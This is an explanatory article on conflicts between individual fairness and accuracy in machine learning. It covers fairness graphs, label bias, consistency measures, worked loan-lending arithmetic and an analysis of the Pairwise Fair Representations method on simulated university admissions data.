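# When Individual Fairness Conflicts with Accuracy Because Fairness Judgements Disagree with Recorded Outcomes

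## Individual fairness, judgements of equal desert and recorded outcomes

Individual fairness requires systems that make predictions or decisions about people to treat two people similarly if they are similar for the purpose at hand. Many such systems learn from past cases: a developer collects people's attributes and what later happened to them, then trains a model to predict the outcome from the attributes. The fairness requirement can then conflict with the data.

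Suppose two defendants, Ana and Ben, are waiting for a decision on release. People who know the courts read both files and conclude that the two are equally deserving and should get the same prediction. In the data, police arrested Ben again within two years but did not arrest Ana. A model that predicts only "re-arrest" or "no re-arrest" therefore cannot give them the same prediction without being wrong about one of them, according to the data.

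A fairness judgement states that two people deserve the same treatment. Ana and Ben form a conflicting pair because a fairness judgement links them but their recorded outcomes differ. When linked people have the same recorded outcome, the judgement is consistent with the data. When they have identical attributes, no model could have told them apart, so the judgement does not reduce accuracy any further. The conflict with accuracy comes from pairs whose outcomes differ and whose attributes differ in a way that a model could use to separate them.

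### The original definition and its missing distance

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the idea its standard form. In words, the difference in how a system treats two people may be no larger than the distance between them. As a formula, for every pair of people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between the two people, near 0 when they are alike for the task and near 1 when they are very different. M(x) is the treatment of x, which may be a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes. D measures how far apart two lotteries are. For a yes-or-no decision, a common choice of D is the difference between the two chances of a yes. If x has a 70% chance of a loan and y is at distance 0.1 from x, then y's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

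The lotteries solve a problem with yes-or-no rules, which have a cut-off somewhere that can separate two nearly identical people. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) proved that a rule that picks from a list of separate outcomes, and uses all of them, will treat some pair of similar people differently.

The condition does not determine who should get the loan. A lender that gives everybody the same chance satisfies it. Dwork and colleagues therefore combined it with a loss function, which represents what the lender wants, and looked for the treatment that meets the condition with the lowest expected loss. Which treatments meet the condition depends on the distance d. They expected a regulator to impose this distance, or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. Ideally it would capture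 the truth about who is similar to whom; failing that, it would be society's best approximation. They acknowledged that obtaining such a distance was among the hardest parts of the framework.

A hiring example in *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) illustrates the difficulty of measuring how similar people are. One applicant has a bachelor's degree and a year of relevant work, another has a master's degree and the same year of work, and a third is also eligible. An employer may have firm views on whom to hire and still be unable to put a number on how much closer the first applicant is to the second than to the third, if at all.

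### From distances to a fairness graph

In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) called the need for a distance between people the most significant barrier to using individual fairness in practice, and proposed learning one from a fair-minded human arbiter by asking mostly easy questions. It is easy to judge whether A is closer to B or to C, but hard to rate the distance from A to B between 0 and 1, and harder still to give many such ratings consistently. Ilvento's procedure uses the easy questions to sort everybody by distance from one reference person, then asks for numbers at only a few points along the ordering. The result may understate some distances, but this doesn't harm fairness because a smaller distance makes the condition stricter.

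In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) argued that experts find it much easier to say whether two people are equally deserving than to say how similar they are. They therefore used judgements of equal desert instead of numerical similarity scores. In academic hiring, for example, successful researchers in programming languages tend to have fewer citations than successful researchers in machine learning, but a recruiter who knows both fields can match equally strong candidates across them without a formula for converting citations. Similarly, retaking the SAT, a US college admission test, costs money and only the best score counts, so an expert might match a Black student with a white student whose score is slightly higher.

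Each yes links two people in a network called the fairness graph. In terms of the older definition, a link works like a distance of zero, and a missing link imposes no constraint, so the graph loses the degrees of similarity in between. If A is linked to B and B to C, requiring strict equality across links also forces A and C to be treated equally, even if nobody would call those two equally deserving. Lahoti and colleagues avoid this by reducing differences across links instead of forbidding them. Before a model learns from the data, their method, Pairwise Fair Representations (PFR), re-describes people so that linked individuals lie close together.

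When people come from groups that an expert cannot easily compare, Lahoti and colleagues build the graph by ranking people within each group and linking those in the same band of their own group's ranking, so that the top tenth of one group connects to the top tenth of the other. They regard any such graph as subjective, noisy and probably incomplete. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) still assumes that similarity information exists for only some pairs, partly because expert annotation is expensive.

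### Recorded outcomes, true outcomes and desert

Whether a conflicting pair shows a fault in the judgement or in the data depends on what the data represent. Writers on the subject use "ground truth" loosely, and the term can refer to different things.

A recorded outcome, such as a re-arrest, is supposed to stand for a true outcome, such as a new offence, whether or not police made an arrest. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) considers two groups that reoffend equally often, one of which is much more likely to face arrest for the same crime. Suppose 40 in every 100 people reoffend in both groups, and police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The data then contain 30 re-arrests per 100 people in the first group and 20 in the second. A model trained on those data will learn a difference in policing as though it were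 a difference in conduct. A systematic gap between recorded and true outcomes that differs between groups is called label bias. Random clerical errors that affect everyone equally also make records wrong, but they do not create this difference between groups.

Even perfect records would not settle what a person deserves. The people who compared Ana's and Ben's files were judging what could be known at the time of the decision, and perhaps also what hardships each had faced. Chance alone therefore produces many conflicts between these judgements and outcomes. If two people each have exactly a 30% risk of reoffending, independently of one another, their true outcomes will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The judgement that they were equal would still be correct, and so would a model that gave both a risk of 30%.

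A pair can conflict because a record is wrong, because luck affected an outcome, because the judgement is mistaken, or because the judge cares about something other than the likelihood of the outcome. Lahoti and colleagues are mainly concerned with wrong records. They argue that fairness rules exist to address inequities that the training data fail to capture, and that when labels may be biased, the aim of fairness conflicts with the aim of learning the labels.

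### Two assumptions about unequal data

Usually nobody can check which explanation holds, because the true quantities cannot be observed. Friedler and colleagues centre their analysis on this problem. They distinguish a construct space, which holds the qualities a decision-maker would like to use (such as a college applicant's grit), from an observed space, which holds the available measurements (such as a survey score for grit), and a decision space, which holds the outcomes. A fair process treats people alike when they are close in the construct space. Because designers can see only the observed space, they have to assume something about how it relates to the construct space.

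Under one assumption, "what you see is what you get", distances between people in the data match the real distances, up to a very small error. An admissions office makes this assumption when it trusts test scores and school grades to compare applicants' ability. Under the opposite assumption, "we're all equal", the groups have almost the same distribution of the relevant qualities, and gaps in the data come from the way those qualities were measured. Friedler and colleagues cite research showing that verbal questions in the SAT function differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of ability.

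A decision-maker can also mean "We're all equal" as a moral claim that differences outside people's control should not count, even though the groups may really differ at the time of decision, for instance because of poor neighbourhood schools. The mathematics is the same as under the factual reading, but better data would not refute the moral claim.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification* expresses the two assumptions in terms of outcomes. The first is that true outcomes equal recorded ones, and the second is that true outcomes do not depend on group. Together they imply that recorded outcomes do not depend on group either. So when recorded rates differ between groups by more than chance, at least one assumption is false. Both may be false, since biased measurement can exaggerate a real difference.

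Which remedy is sound depends on which assumption holds. Friedler and colleagues show that treating people alike when they look alike in the data is enough for fairness if the data are faithful, and that treating groups equally guarantees non-discrimination if the groups are equal underneath. If the groups really do differ, treating them equally gives members of the stronger group worse decisions than less able members of the other. A fairness graph that links the top tenth of one group to the top tenth of another assumes that equal ranks mean equal desert, which is close to the assumption that "we're all equal".

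### The measures

Most of the examples in the table below use one invented case. Groups A and B, with 100 students each, enter university. Completing a degree counts as the positive outcome, and 50 students in A and 30 in B do so. A model correctly predicts completion for 40 of the 50 completers in A and 24 of the 30 in B. It wrongly predicts completion for 10 of the 50 non-completers in A and 14 of the 70 in B.

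| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of a group with the positive recorded outcome | 0.50 in A, 0.30 in B |
| Accuracy | Share of predictions that match the outcomes used for scoring | 160 of 200 correct: 0.80 |
| AUC | Chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | Positives score 0.9 and 0.4, negatives 0.6 and 0.2; the positive wins 3 of 4 pairings: 0.75 |
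| Equal opportunity | The model correctly identifies positive cases at the same rate in every group | 40 of 50 and 24 of 30, both 0.80: satisfied |
| Equalised odds | Equal opportunity, plus equal rates of false positives | 10 of 50 and 14 of 70, both 0.20: satisfied |
| Equal selection rates (demographic parity) | The same share of each group gets a positive prediction | 50 of 100 and 38 of 100: violated |
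| Consistency | One minus the average difference in predictions between linked people | Yes-or-no predictions differ across 1 of 5 links: 0.80 |

Two group fairness rules, equalised odds and equal selection rates, can conflict. A group's selection rate is its true positive rate times its base rate, plus its false positive rate times one minus the base rate. When base rates differ between groups, a model can satisfy both rules only by giving completers and non-completers the same chance of a positive prediction, which makes it useless for predicting who will complete.

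Accuracy, AUC, base rates, equal opportunity and equalised odds all depend on outcomes, so biased records distort them unless a study can score against true outcomes. Consistency and selection rates are calculated from predictions alone, so biased labels don't distort these measures, but a model can score well on them while predicting outcomes poorly. In one test by Lahoti and colleagues, a rival method reached the highest consistency by accepting almost every applicant, with an AUC of about 0.55.

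### Objections to consistency

Two measures are called consistency. Lahoti and colleagues compare linked people pair by pair, as in the table. The older measure, which the fairness toolkit AIF360 provides, compares each person's prediction with the average prediction for that person's nearest neighbours in the data (five by default) and uses no human judgements. Averaging can hide differences. For example, someone with a score of 0.5 whose two neighbours score 0 and 1 matches their average but differs from both.

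Waller and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consistency*, objected that this older version uses an average, which can obscure how individuals fare, and that its result depends on the distance measure used to pick the neighbours. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2026) restates both objections. As an example of the first objection, consistency among ten people is 0.90 if five get the same prediction as all their neighbours and the other five get the same prediction as four of their five neighbours. It is also 0.90 if nine get the same prediction as all their neighbours and the tenth gets a prediction that none of their neighbours got.

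Waller and colleagues therefore score each person separately and calculate the share of people whose scores reach a threshold. With the threshold at one half, this share is 1.0 for the first group of ten and 0.9 for the second. A companion measure adds up the scores of the people who reach the threshold and divides the total by the number of people in the whole population.

Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, applied these measures to COMPAS, a widely used set of records on American defendants. An ordinary model had an average consistency of 0.88 with five neighbours, but about one defendant in ten got a different prediction from most of their neighbours. The same model's consistency was 0.83 with fifteen neighbours, so the score depends on the number of neighbours compared. Training the model with a strong emphasis on similar treatment raised five-neighbour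 consistency to 0.99 but lowered AUC from 0.67 to about 0.62.

Zhao and Ng also scored individuals with their own measure, which compares predicted probabilities, whereas the measure used by Waller and colleagues compares yes-or-no predictions. If two defendants have predicted probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, their predictions are almost the same under Zhao and Ng's measure but opposite under the other. The two measures improved together on average, but for the ordinary COMPAS model their rankings of individual defendants were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.04. An auditor looking for people whom a model treats differently from similar people would therefore get a different list from each measure.

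The fairness-graph version does not need a distance, but it depends on the judgement of whoever drew the links. Its consistency score is still an average, so it can hide violations concentrated on one person. In a graph of 100 links with yes-or-no predictions and a consistency of 0.95, five links join people who received different predictions, and all five may involve the same person.

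## A loan example: what treating two people alike costs

Suppose a lender sorts loan applicants into two profiles, A and B, with 100 people in each. Applicants with the same profile look identical in the lender's files, so a model cannot tell them apart. In the records, 80 A applicants and 40 B applicants repaid their loans. People who know both kinds of applicant judge them equally deserving of a loan, which links the two profiles in a fairness graph.

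According to the records, the lender makes an error when it approves someone who defaulted or refuses someone who repaid. Approving A and refusing B produces 20 errors among the A applicants and 40 among the B applicants, or 60 in 200 (30%). No model can do better with these files. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) restate the standard result in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*. If p is a person's chance of the positive outcome, the lowest possible error rate is the average, over everyone, of the smaller of p and 1 − p. The smaller value is 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so the average is 0.3.

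If the lender has to treat the two profiles alike, it can approve everyone, with 20 + 60 = 80 errors (40%), or refuse everyone, with 80 + 40 = 120 errors (60%). A lottery that gives every applicant the same chance of a loan has an error rate between these two, so approving everyone is the most accurate way to treat them equally. The fairness judgement therefore lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points.

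Treating the two profiles alike adds error because their repayment rates lie on opposite sides of one half. If B's rate had been 55%, the lender would have approved both profiles anyway, and the fairness judgement would have added no error. When the rates lie on opposite sides, the lender has to reverse its decision for the profile whose rate is nearer to one half. If the profiles are equal in size, the added error equals the distance of that rate from one half, here 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

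### The cost in scores

Many lenders predict a chance of repayment before they decide anything. A common way to grade such a score is squared error, also known as the Brier loss: the squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a repayment counts as 1 and a default as 0. If a profile has repayment rate p and everyone in it gets the score s, the average squared error is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = p(1 − p) + (s − p)²

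The term p(1 − p) comes from chance, and no choice of score reduces it. The term (s − p)² is the error added by using a score other than p.

Now take two profiles of equal size with rates p and q. A common score s adds ½[(s − p)² + (s − q)²] per person. This is smallest when s lies halfway between the two rates. Each profile is then (p − q)/2 away from its own rate, and the added error is

(p − q)² / 4

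In the loan example the common score is 0.6, and squared error rises by 0.4²/4 = 0.04 per person, from 0.20 to 0.24. This increase is proportional to the square of the gap between the two original scores, so a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.4 would make it one-sixteenth as large. If a share w of the applicants has profile A, the factor 1/4 becomes w(1 − w), and the increase falls to 0.0144 when only one applicant in ten has profile B. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) shows more generally that if the original scores are the true probabilities, the increase in squared error equals the average squared change in the scores.

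People may also accept a small gap between linked applicants' scores. If they allow a gap of 0.1, the scores that add the least squared error are 0.65 for A and 0.55 for B, which add 0.0225. With a cut-off at 0.5, both applicants get loans. But the lender could also comply by moving both scores towards 0.5, to 0.575 and 0.475, and still approve A and refuse B. A limit on score gaps therefore does not ensure that linked people receive the same decision. Shah moved a model's scores for the COMPAS defendants towards 0.5 in the same way. The share of compared pairs that exceeded the allowed gap fell from 22% to zero. Accuracy stayed at 68.1% because no decision changed, while squared error rose from 0.211 to 0.244.

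### Chance differences and predictable gaps

Conflicting pairs with identical attributes don't increase the error, and they can be common. In profile A, 1,600 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or about a third, consist of one person who repaid and one who defaulted. Linking all of them would leave the error at 30%.

Conversely, a link can reduce accuracy even when the recorded outcomes agree. If a judge links an A applicant who repaid to a B applicant who repaid, treating them strictly alike still forces the model to give both profiles the same score, because the profile is its only input. Counting conflicting pairs is therefore a poor way to estimate the loss of accuracy. The loss depends on the predictable gap, which is the difference between the repayment rates a model would predict for linked people from their attributes.

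How well a lender can predict repayment depends on what it records. Suppose the lender starts to record how long applicants have held their jobs, and this splits profile A into 50 people who all repaid and 50 people of whom 30 repaid. Some of the variation that looked like chance is now predictable. A judgement that the two groups should be treated alike used to add no error, but now adds an average of 0.04 to the squared error per A applicant. More data can therefore increase the error that a fairness judgement adds, even if the judgement stays the same.

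### Chains of links

Suppose a judge also links B with a new profile C, which has 100 applicants and a repayment rate of 20%. Strict equality then requires the same decision for A and C, although nobody compared them. Approving everyone now produces 160 errors in 300, and refusing everyone produces 140, so a lender that wants the fewest errors refuses everyone. Its error rate rises from 27% without any links to 47%, and the A applicants lose their loans because of a comparison between B and C.

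Shah gives a formula for how far scores have to move to satisfy a whole fairness graph. Each link carries an allowance, which is the largest gap in scores that the judges permit, and allowances add up along a chain of links. Let h(u) be the original score of person u. Let ρ(u, v) be the smallest total allowance along any chain from u to v, or 1 if no chain joins them or the total exceeds 1. The smallest change that makes all the scores comply is

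r = ½ × the largest value of |h(u) − h(v)| − ρ(u, v) over all pairs

and r is zero if no pair exceeds its allowance. Here r measures the change to whichever score moves most. The half appears because two people's scores can close an excess gap from both ends.

With scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 and an allowance of 0.1 per link, A and B exceed their allowance by 0.3, and B and C exceed theirs by 0.1. A and C differ by 0.6, but the chain between them allows only 0.2, so they exceed it by 0.4. The formula gives r = 0.2, and the scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 comply. A and C, the pair that nobody judged, determine the size of the change. An allowance above zero also limits how far a chain reaches. At 0.1 per link, people ten links apart do not constrain each other, because their scores may differ by as much as 1.

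Sets of fairness judgements that each require a small change to scores can require a much larger change when combined. In one of Shah's examples, five people have scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and linked people's scores may differ by at most 0.05. One set of judgements links the lowest two people as one pair and the next two as another, which requires a change of 0.1. A second set links the highest two and the two just below them in the same way, and also requires a change of 0.1. Imposing both sets joins all five people in one chain and requires a change of 0.4. Shah proves that for n people, combining alternative sets of judgements requires at most n − 1 times the change needed for the most demanding single set, and this example reaches that limit.

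The formula keeps the largest individual change small, which can give a different result from keeping the total loss small. If A, B and C must all receive the same score, the formula gives them 0.5, halfway between their highest and lowest original scores, while the common score with the lowest squared error is the average of their original scores, about 0.47.

### When the records are wrong

Suppose profile B's true repayment rate is 80%, the same as profile A's, but the files record half of B's repayments as defaults, perhaps because the branches that serve B applicants book late payments as defaults and other branches do not. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) expresses label bias as an equation. Applied to loans, the recorded repayment rate is the share of applicants who repay and are recorded as repaying, plus the share who default but are recorded as repaying.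 For B this gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4, so the lender's files look the same as before.

On the records, equal treatment still seems to raise the error from 30% to 40%. On true outcomes, approving A and refusing B turns away 80 B applicants who would have repaid and approves 20 A applicants who default, which is 100 errors in 200, or 50%. Approving everyone produces 40 errors, or 20%, so equal treatment lowers the true error by 30 points.

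Dutta, Wei and colleagues proved a general version of this reversal in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019). There are always ideal data on which the fairest classifier is also the most accurate, even though the same classifier shows a trade-off when scored against the biased dataset. For this reason, Favier and colleagues call the trade-off false. Neither argument shows that a particular dataset is biased. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that this is hard to check because observing the missing outcomes can be expensive, or unethical if it means leaving sick patients untreated, so developers fall back on historical data.

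Biased records also distort comparisons between groups. When the lender approves A and refuses B, its decisions match the records for 80% of A and 60% of B, a gap of 20 points. Approving everyone widens that gap to 40 points. Measured against true outcomes, the same change reduces the gap from 60 points to zero. Researchers call this the "biased ruler" effect, and it also occurs in image analysis. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports an experiment on models that outline objects in photographs. As label corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the measured performance gap between groups narrowed from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap widened from 5.5 to 17.0.

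The damage from label bias depends on how many people it pushes across the cut-off. If the files had missed only a fifth of B's repayments, B's recorded rate would be 64% and the lender would still approve them. Real groups include people close to the cut-off, so smaller distortions can matter. The experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) flipped a fifth, four-fifths or all of a disadvantaged group's positive labels. This strongly affected how often the models recognised the group's positive cases, and even flipping a fifth of the labels had a sizeable effect on fairness. Label bias did more harm than underrepresenting the group in the data.

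Equal treatment does not always correct the errors caused by biased records. When the lender uses scores, giving everyone 0.6 halves the avoidable squared error, from 0.08 to 0.04, but underrates all applicants, including the A applicants, whose true rate is 0.8. With more severe bias, equal treatment can increase the error. If the files recorded only 10% of B applicants as repaying, the common decision that best fits the records would be to refuse everyone. The true error would then be 80%, compared with 50% if the lender had ignored the fairness judgement. Favier and colleagues likewise found cases where minimising a fairness measure on biased data does not recover the fair outcome.

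### When the judgement is wrong

Now suppose the records are right, so B applicants repay 40% of the time and the people who judged the two profiles equally likely to repay were mistaken. Equal treatment then raises the true error from 30% to 40%, the same increase as the error measured against the records.

Error rates do not show who bears this loss, because they count a default the same as rejecting someone who would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* that a default costs a lender more than a repaid loan earns. Suppose a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default loses 2. Lending only to A earns 40 units, since 80 repayments earn 80 and 20 defaults lose 40. Adding the loans to B loses 80 units, since 40 repayments earn 40 and 60 defaults lose 120. The lender ends up with a net loss of 40 units, and 60 B applicants have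 debts they failed to repay.

A lender that is free to choose any equal treatment would refuse everyone and earn nothing instead of 40 units. The 80 A applicants who would have repaid would go without loans, and the B applicants would not benefit from the judgement made on their behalf.

Approval can also hurt the borrower. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models lending in which repayment raises a borrower's credit score and default lowers it. It shows that fairness rules can reduce the average score of the group they are meant to protect, even where maximising profit alone would not. Suppose a repayment adds 1 point and a default takes away 2. Lending to B applicants then lowers their average score by 0.8 points if they repay 40% of the time, but raises it by 0.4 if they repay 80% of the time. So the same approvals harm or help B depending on whether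 the records are right. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that fairness rules cause such harm in fewer cases when the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay.

Accuracy can improve because borrowers become worse off. Suppose defaults damage the B applicants' finances so badly that only 10% of them would repay another loan. A lender that refuses them all next time makes 10 errors per 100 people, down from 40. Valdrighi and colleagues showed that a lending rule can become more accurate in this way after it takes effect. Loans can also improve people's prospects. In their model, a fairer rule can end up cheaper for the lender if approving borderline applicants from the disadvantaged group leaves them in a state that costs the lender less than refusing them would.

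### Three kinds of gain for B

A claim that equal treatment benefits B can mean that more B applicants get loans, that decisions about B match the records more often, or that they match the truth more often. The table counts each of these per 100 B applicants.

| Measure | Lender refuses B | Lender approves B |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 0 | 100 |
| Decisions that match the records | 60 | 40 |
| Decisions that match the truth, if the records are right | 60 | 40 |
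| Decisions that match the truth, if the files show half of B's repayments as defaults | 20 | 80 |

Whether or not the records are right, approvals rise by the same amount and accuracy on the records falls by the same amount, so the lender cannot use either change to tell whether B applicants received loans they could repay. Only accuracy measured against the truth differs between the two cases, and the lender cannot calculate it from its files.

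If the lender was already making the best decision for each profile, equal treatment cannot raise accuracy for B applicants, as measured against the records. If a fairness method raises that accuracy by more than chance would explain, the original model must have predicted B applicants' recorded outcomes poorly, for example because it had learned mostly from A applicants.

### Definitions that rely on the labels

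Some definitions of individual fairness use recorded outcomes instead of human judgements. In *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) treat the label as a description of a person's merit. For yes-or-no outcomes, two people from different groups count as similar if their labels match. Each similar pair adds a penalty equal to the squared difference between the model's predictions for the two people, and the total is averaged over all cross-group pairs.

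This definition links only people with the same outcome, so a perfect predictor incurs no penalty. But chance makes perfect prediction impossible, so the conflict returns. If A and B are the two groups, with scores of 0.8 and 0.4, then 3,200 of the 10,000 pairs across the groups consist of two people who repaid and 1,200 of two who defaulted. Each of these 4,400 pairs adds a squared gap of 0.16, so the penalty averages 0.07 over all 10,000 pairs. The lender can remove it only by giving both groups the same score, which causes the loss derived above. Berk and colleagues note that a constant prediction always minimises their penalties. In tests on six datasets, they found that the individual version generally reduced accuracy more than the group version.

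Under label bias, the definition also compares the wrong people. It treats the 40 B applicants whose repayments were recorded as defaults as similar to A's defaulters. Based on true outcomes, 6,400 pairs would consist of an A applicant and a B applicant who both repaid. Based on the records, only 3,200 do. This number falls as more of B's repayments are recorded as defaults, and would reach zero if all of them were.

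Li, Wu and Su (2022), in *Accurate Fairness*, use labels differently. They count two people as similar if they differ only in sensitive attributes such as sex, race or age, and use the label as the target for both. If y is the recorded outcome of person x, the prediction f(x′) for any similar person x′ has to satisfy

D(y, f(x′)) ≤ K · d(x, x′)

where D and d are distances and K is a constant. A person's distance from themselves is zero, so the condition requires a correct prediction for x and keeps the predictions for similar people close to the same outcome. On three standard datasets, their training method raised the share of predictions that were both correct and unaffected by sensitive attributes from 82.7% to 86.7% on average. Accuracy rose slightly, from 87.1% to 87.4%.

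In the loan example, the result depends on how A and B differ. If they differ in income, they do not count as similar, and the definition leaves out the judgement that they are equally deserving. If they differ only in sex, approving A and refusing B meets the condition for no one. Approving everyone meets it for the 120 people whose records show a repayment, but the error is still 40%. The definition therefore avoids the conflict only when it does not count A and B as similar.

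Li and colleagues acknowledge that recorded outcomes may favour privileged applicants because of historical practices, but their definition still requires predictions to match those outcomes. It therefore requires refusing the 40 B applicants whom the files wrongly list as defaulters, as well as similar A applicants. Lahoti and colleagues' objection to relying on biased labels applies here too. Label-based definitions can detect a model that treats people unequally relative to the records, which is useful when the records are sound, but they give no grounds for saying that the records are wrong.

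A definition can avoid both human judgements and labels. Zhao and Ng measure similarity from people's attributes, after removing the main differences between sensitive groups. They then compare each person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for similar people, or neighbours. A model could therefore match the records perfectly and still do badly on their measure. But the measure can reflect the judgement about A and B only if the two profiles are close in the data. If they are far apart, every applicant's neighbours share that applicant's profile, and a model that approves A and refuses B gets a perfect score. People with no neighbours also get a perfect score automatically, and a quarter of the people tested in one small medical dataset had none.

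## Simulated university admissions: judgements that agree with the labels

PFR, the method of Lahoti and colleagues, uses human judgements to treat some people as similar even though their files look different. It computes a shorter list of numbers for each person, and a developer then trains an ordinary model on these numbers instead of the original attributes. In a simulation of university admissions, PFR made predictions fairer and more accurate, but on real records it slightly reduced overall accuracy.

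### How PFR combines data and judgements

Suppose the training data contain N people with M attributes each, and xᵢ is the list of attributes of person i. PFR first builds a graph from the data alone, which links people to their p nearest neighbours. Protected attributes such as race do not count towards the distance. The link between persons i and j has the weight

W_X(i, j) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / t)

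if either person is among the other's nearest neighbours, and zero otherwise. Here ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two lists of attributes, and the constant t sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Two people with identical attributes have a link of weight 1.

The other input is the fairness graph, whose weight W_F(i, j) is 1 if a fairness judgement links i and j, and 0 otherwise. Judges who can compare everybody can either answer yes or no for individual pairs or sort people into classes of equal desert, for instance by rating them from one to five. If they sort, PFR links everyone in the same class, whatever their group. Sorting is much less work, because placing 100 people in five equal classes takes 100 judgements and produces 950 links.

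When judges cannot fairly compare people from different groups, PFR links people across groups who fall in the same band of their own group's ranking. Lahoti and colleagues expect these separate rankings to carry less group bias because each person is compared only with members of their own group.

PFR looks for new descriptions zᵢ, each with D numbers (fewer than M), that make the following total as small as possible:

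(1 − γ) Σ W_X(i, j) ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + γ Σ W_F(i, j) ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

Both sums run over all pairs of people. The left-hand sum is large if people with similar attributes end up far apart, and the right-hand sum is large if people the judges linked end up far apart. The developer chooses γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The method uses only the data at γ = 0 and only the judgements at γ = 1. Setting γ to one half does not guarantee that the data and the judgements have equal influence, because a graph with many more links contributes more to the total.

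Each new number is a weighted sum of the original attributes. In symbols, zᵢ = Vᵀxᵢ, where V is a table of weights with M rows and D columns, and the raised T means that rows and columns swap places. PFR also requires VᵀV = I, where I is the identity matrix, so the columns of V have length one and are at right angles to each other. Without such a condition, PFR could reduce the total to zero by giving everybody the same description.

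The best V has an exact solution. Let X be the table of attributes with one column per person. For each graph, let L be the table that has each person's total link weight on the diagonal and the link weights, with a minus sign, everywhere else. The columns of V are then the eigenvectors with the D smallest eigenvalues of

X [(1 − γ) L_X + γ L_F] Xᵀ

Each eigenvector of this matrix is a combination of attributes, and its eigenvalue measures how much linked people differ on that combination. PFR therefore keeps the combinations on which linked people differ least.

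Once PFR has found V, it no longer needs the fairness graph. A new applicant with attributes x gets the description Vᵀx, so nobody has to make a fairness judgement about that applicant. PFR does not use recorded outcomes. The developer uses them only to train a model on the new descriptions, and any conflict between the judgements and the labels affects accuracy at that stage.

### The invented applicants

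Lahoti and colleagues simulated 1,000 applicants to graduate school, 600 for training and 400 for testing. The task was to predict who could complete the degree. Each applicant had a group, an academic score, and a supplementary score that represented admission tests, essays and extracurricular activities. The two scores had a correlation of 0.3. One group was privileged, and its supplementary scores were one standard deviation higher on average, as if its members could pay for coaching and retake tests.

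By assumption, this inflation did not make anyone more able. Applicants from the privileged group counted as able to complete the degree if their two scores totalled at least 1, and those from the other group if their scores totalled at least 0. In the privileged group, 51% met their threshold, compared with 48% in the other group.

A simulated judge then assessed whether the applicants in each of 5,538 pairs, drawn at random from the training data, were similar. The judge consisted of two logistic regressions, one for each group, which are standard models that turn a weighted sum of attributes into a probability. If the two applicants' probabilities fell in the same band, the judge answered yes, and this added a link to the fairness graph.

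PFR had the highest AUC of all the methods compared, including a model trained on the unmodified attributes. AUC rose for both groups as γ increased. PFR also accepted the two groups at nearly equal rates and had the lowest and most balanced error rates, although its objective includes no group fairness rule. Since the groups had almost the same base rate, correct predictions were enough to produce this balance. The results were similar in a larger version with 200 additional attributes, half closely related to the academic score and half to the supplementary score.

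Judgements on 600 pairs, or one per training applicant, were enough to reach a consistency of 0.90 and an AUC of 0.95. Those pairs were 0.17% of the 360,000 possible, counting each pair in both orders. Fewer pairs were linked, because only a yes answer creates a link. If the judge used ten bands, about one random pair in ten would share a band, so 600 questions would yield about 60 links.

### Why the links improved the predictions

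A privileged applicant with a total score of 0.7 is below their group's pass mark of 1 and will not complete the degree. An applicant from the other group with a total of 0.3 is above their group's pass mark of 0 and will complete it. A model that relies on the total alone ranks these two applicants in the wrong order.

The published description of the data implies that a single cut-off at 0.5, halfway between the pass marks, misclassifies about 12% of applicants if both scores have a standard deviation of one. The cut-off admits some applicants from the privileged group who will not finish, and it rejects nearly a quarter of those in the other group who would have finished. It makes no other errors.

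Let g be 1 for privileged applicants and 0 for everyone else. The correct rule for both groups is then

academic score + supplementary score − g ≥ 0

Linked applicants can differ in academic score, supplementary score and group, but they hardly differ in this combination. It measures how far an applicant is above or below the pass mark for their own group, and the judge linked people with similar standing in their groups. The combination therefore has a small eigenvalue when γ is high, and PFR keeps it. A model trained on the new descriptions can then classify both groups correctly with one cut-off.

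This also explains why a few hundred answers are enough. The links only have to reveal one combination of three attributes, which applies to every applicant, including those the judge never saw.

The gain within each group probably has a related cause. When a model has no information about groups, a high supplementary score is partly a sign of coaching, so the model gives it less weight than the academic score. But the two scores count equally towards the degree in both groups, so the lower weight puts some people in the wrong order even within a group. The links help to correct this order.

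### What the simulated judge already knew

Lahoti and colleagues do not say which outcome the judge's two models were trained to predict, and Lahoti's doctoral thesis (2021) repeats the description without adding this detail. A logistic regression must be trained on some outcome, and the simulation contains only one, the true ability to complete the degree. The judge's models were therefore almost certainly trained on the same labels later used to score the predictions. If so, the agreement between judgements and labels was an assumption of the simulation rather than a result.

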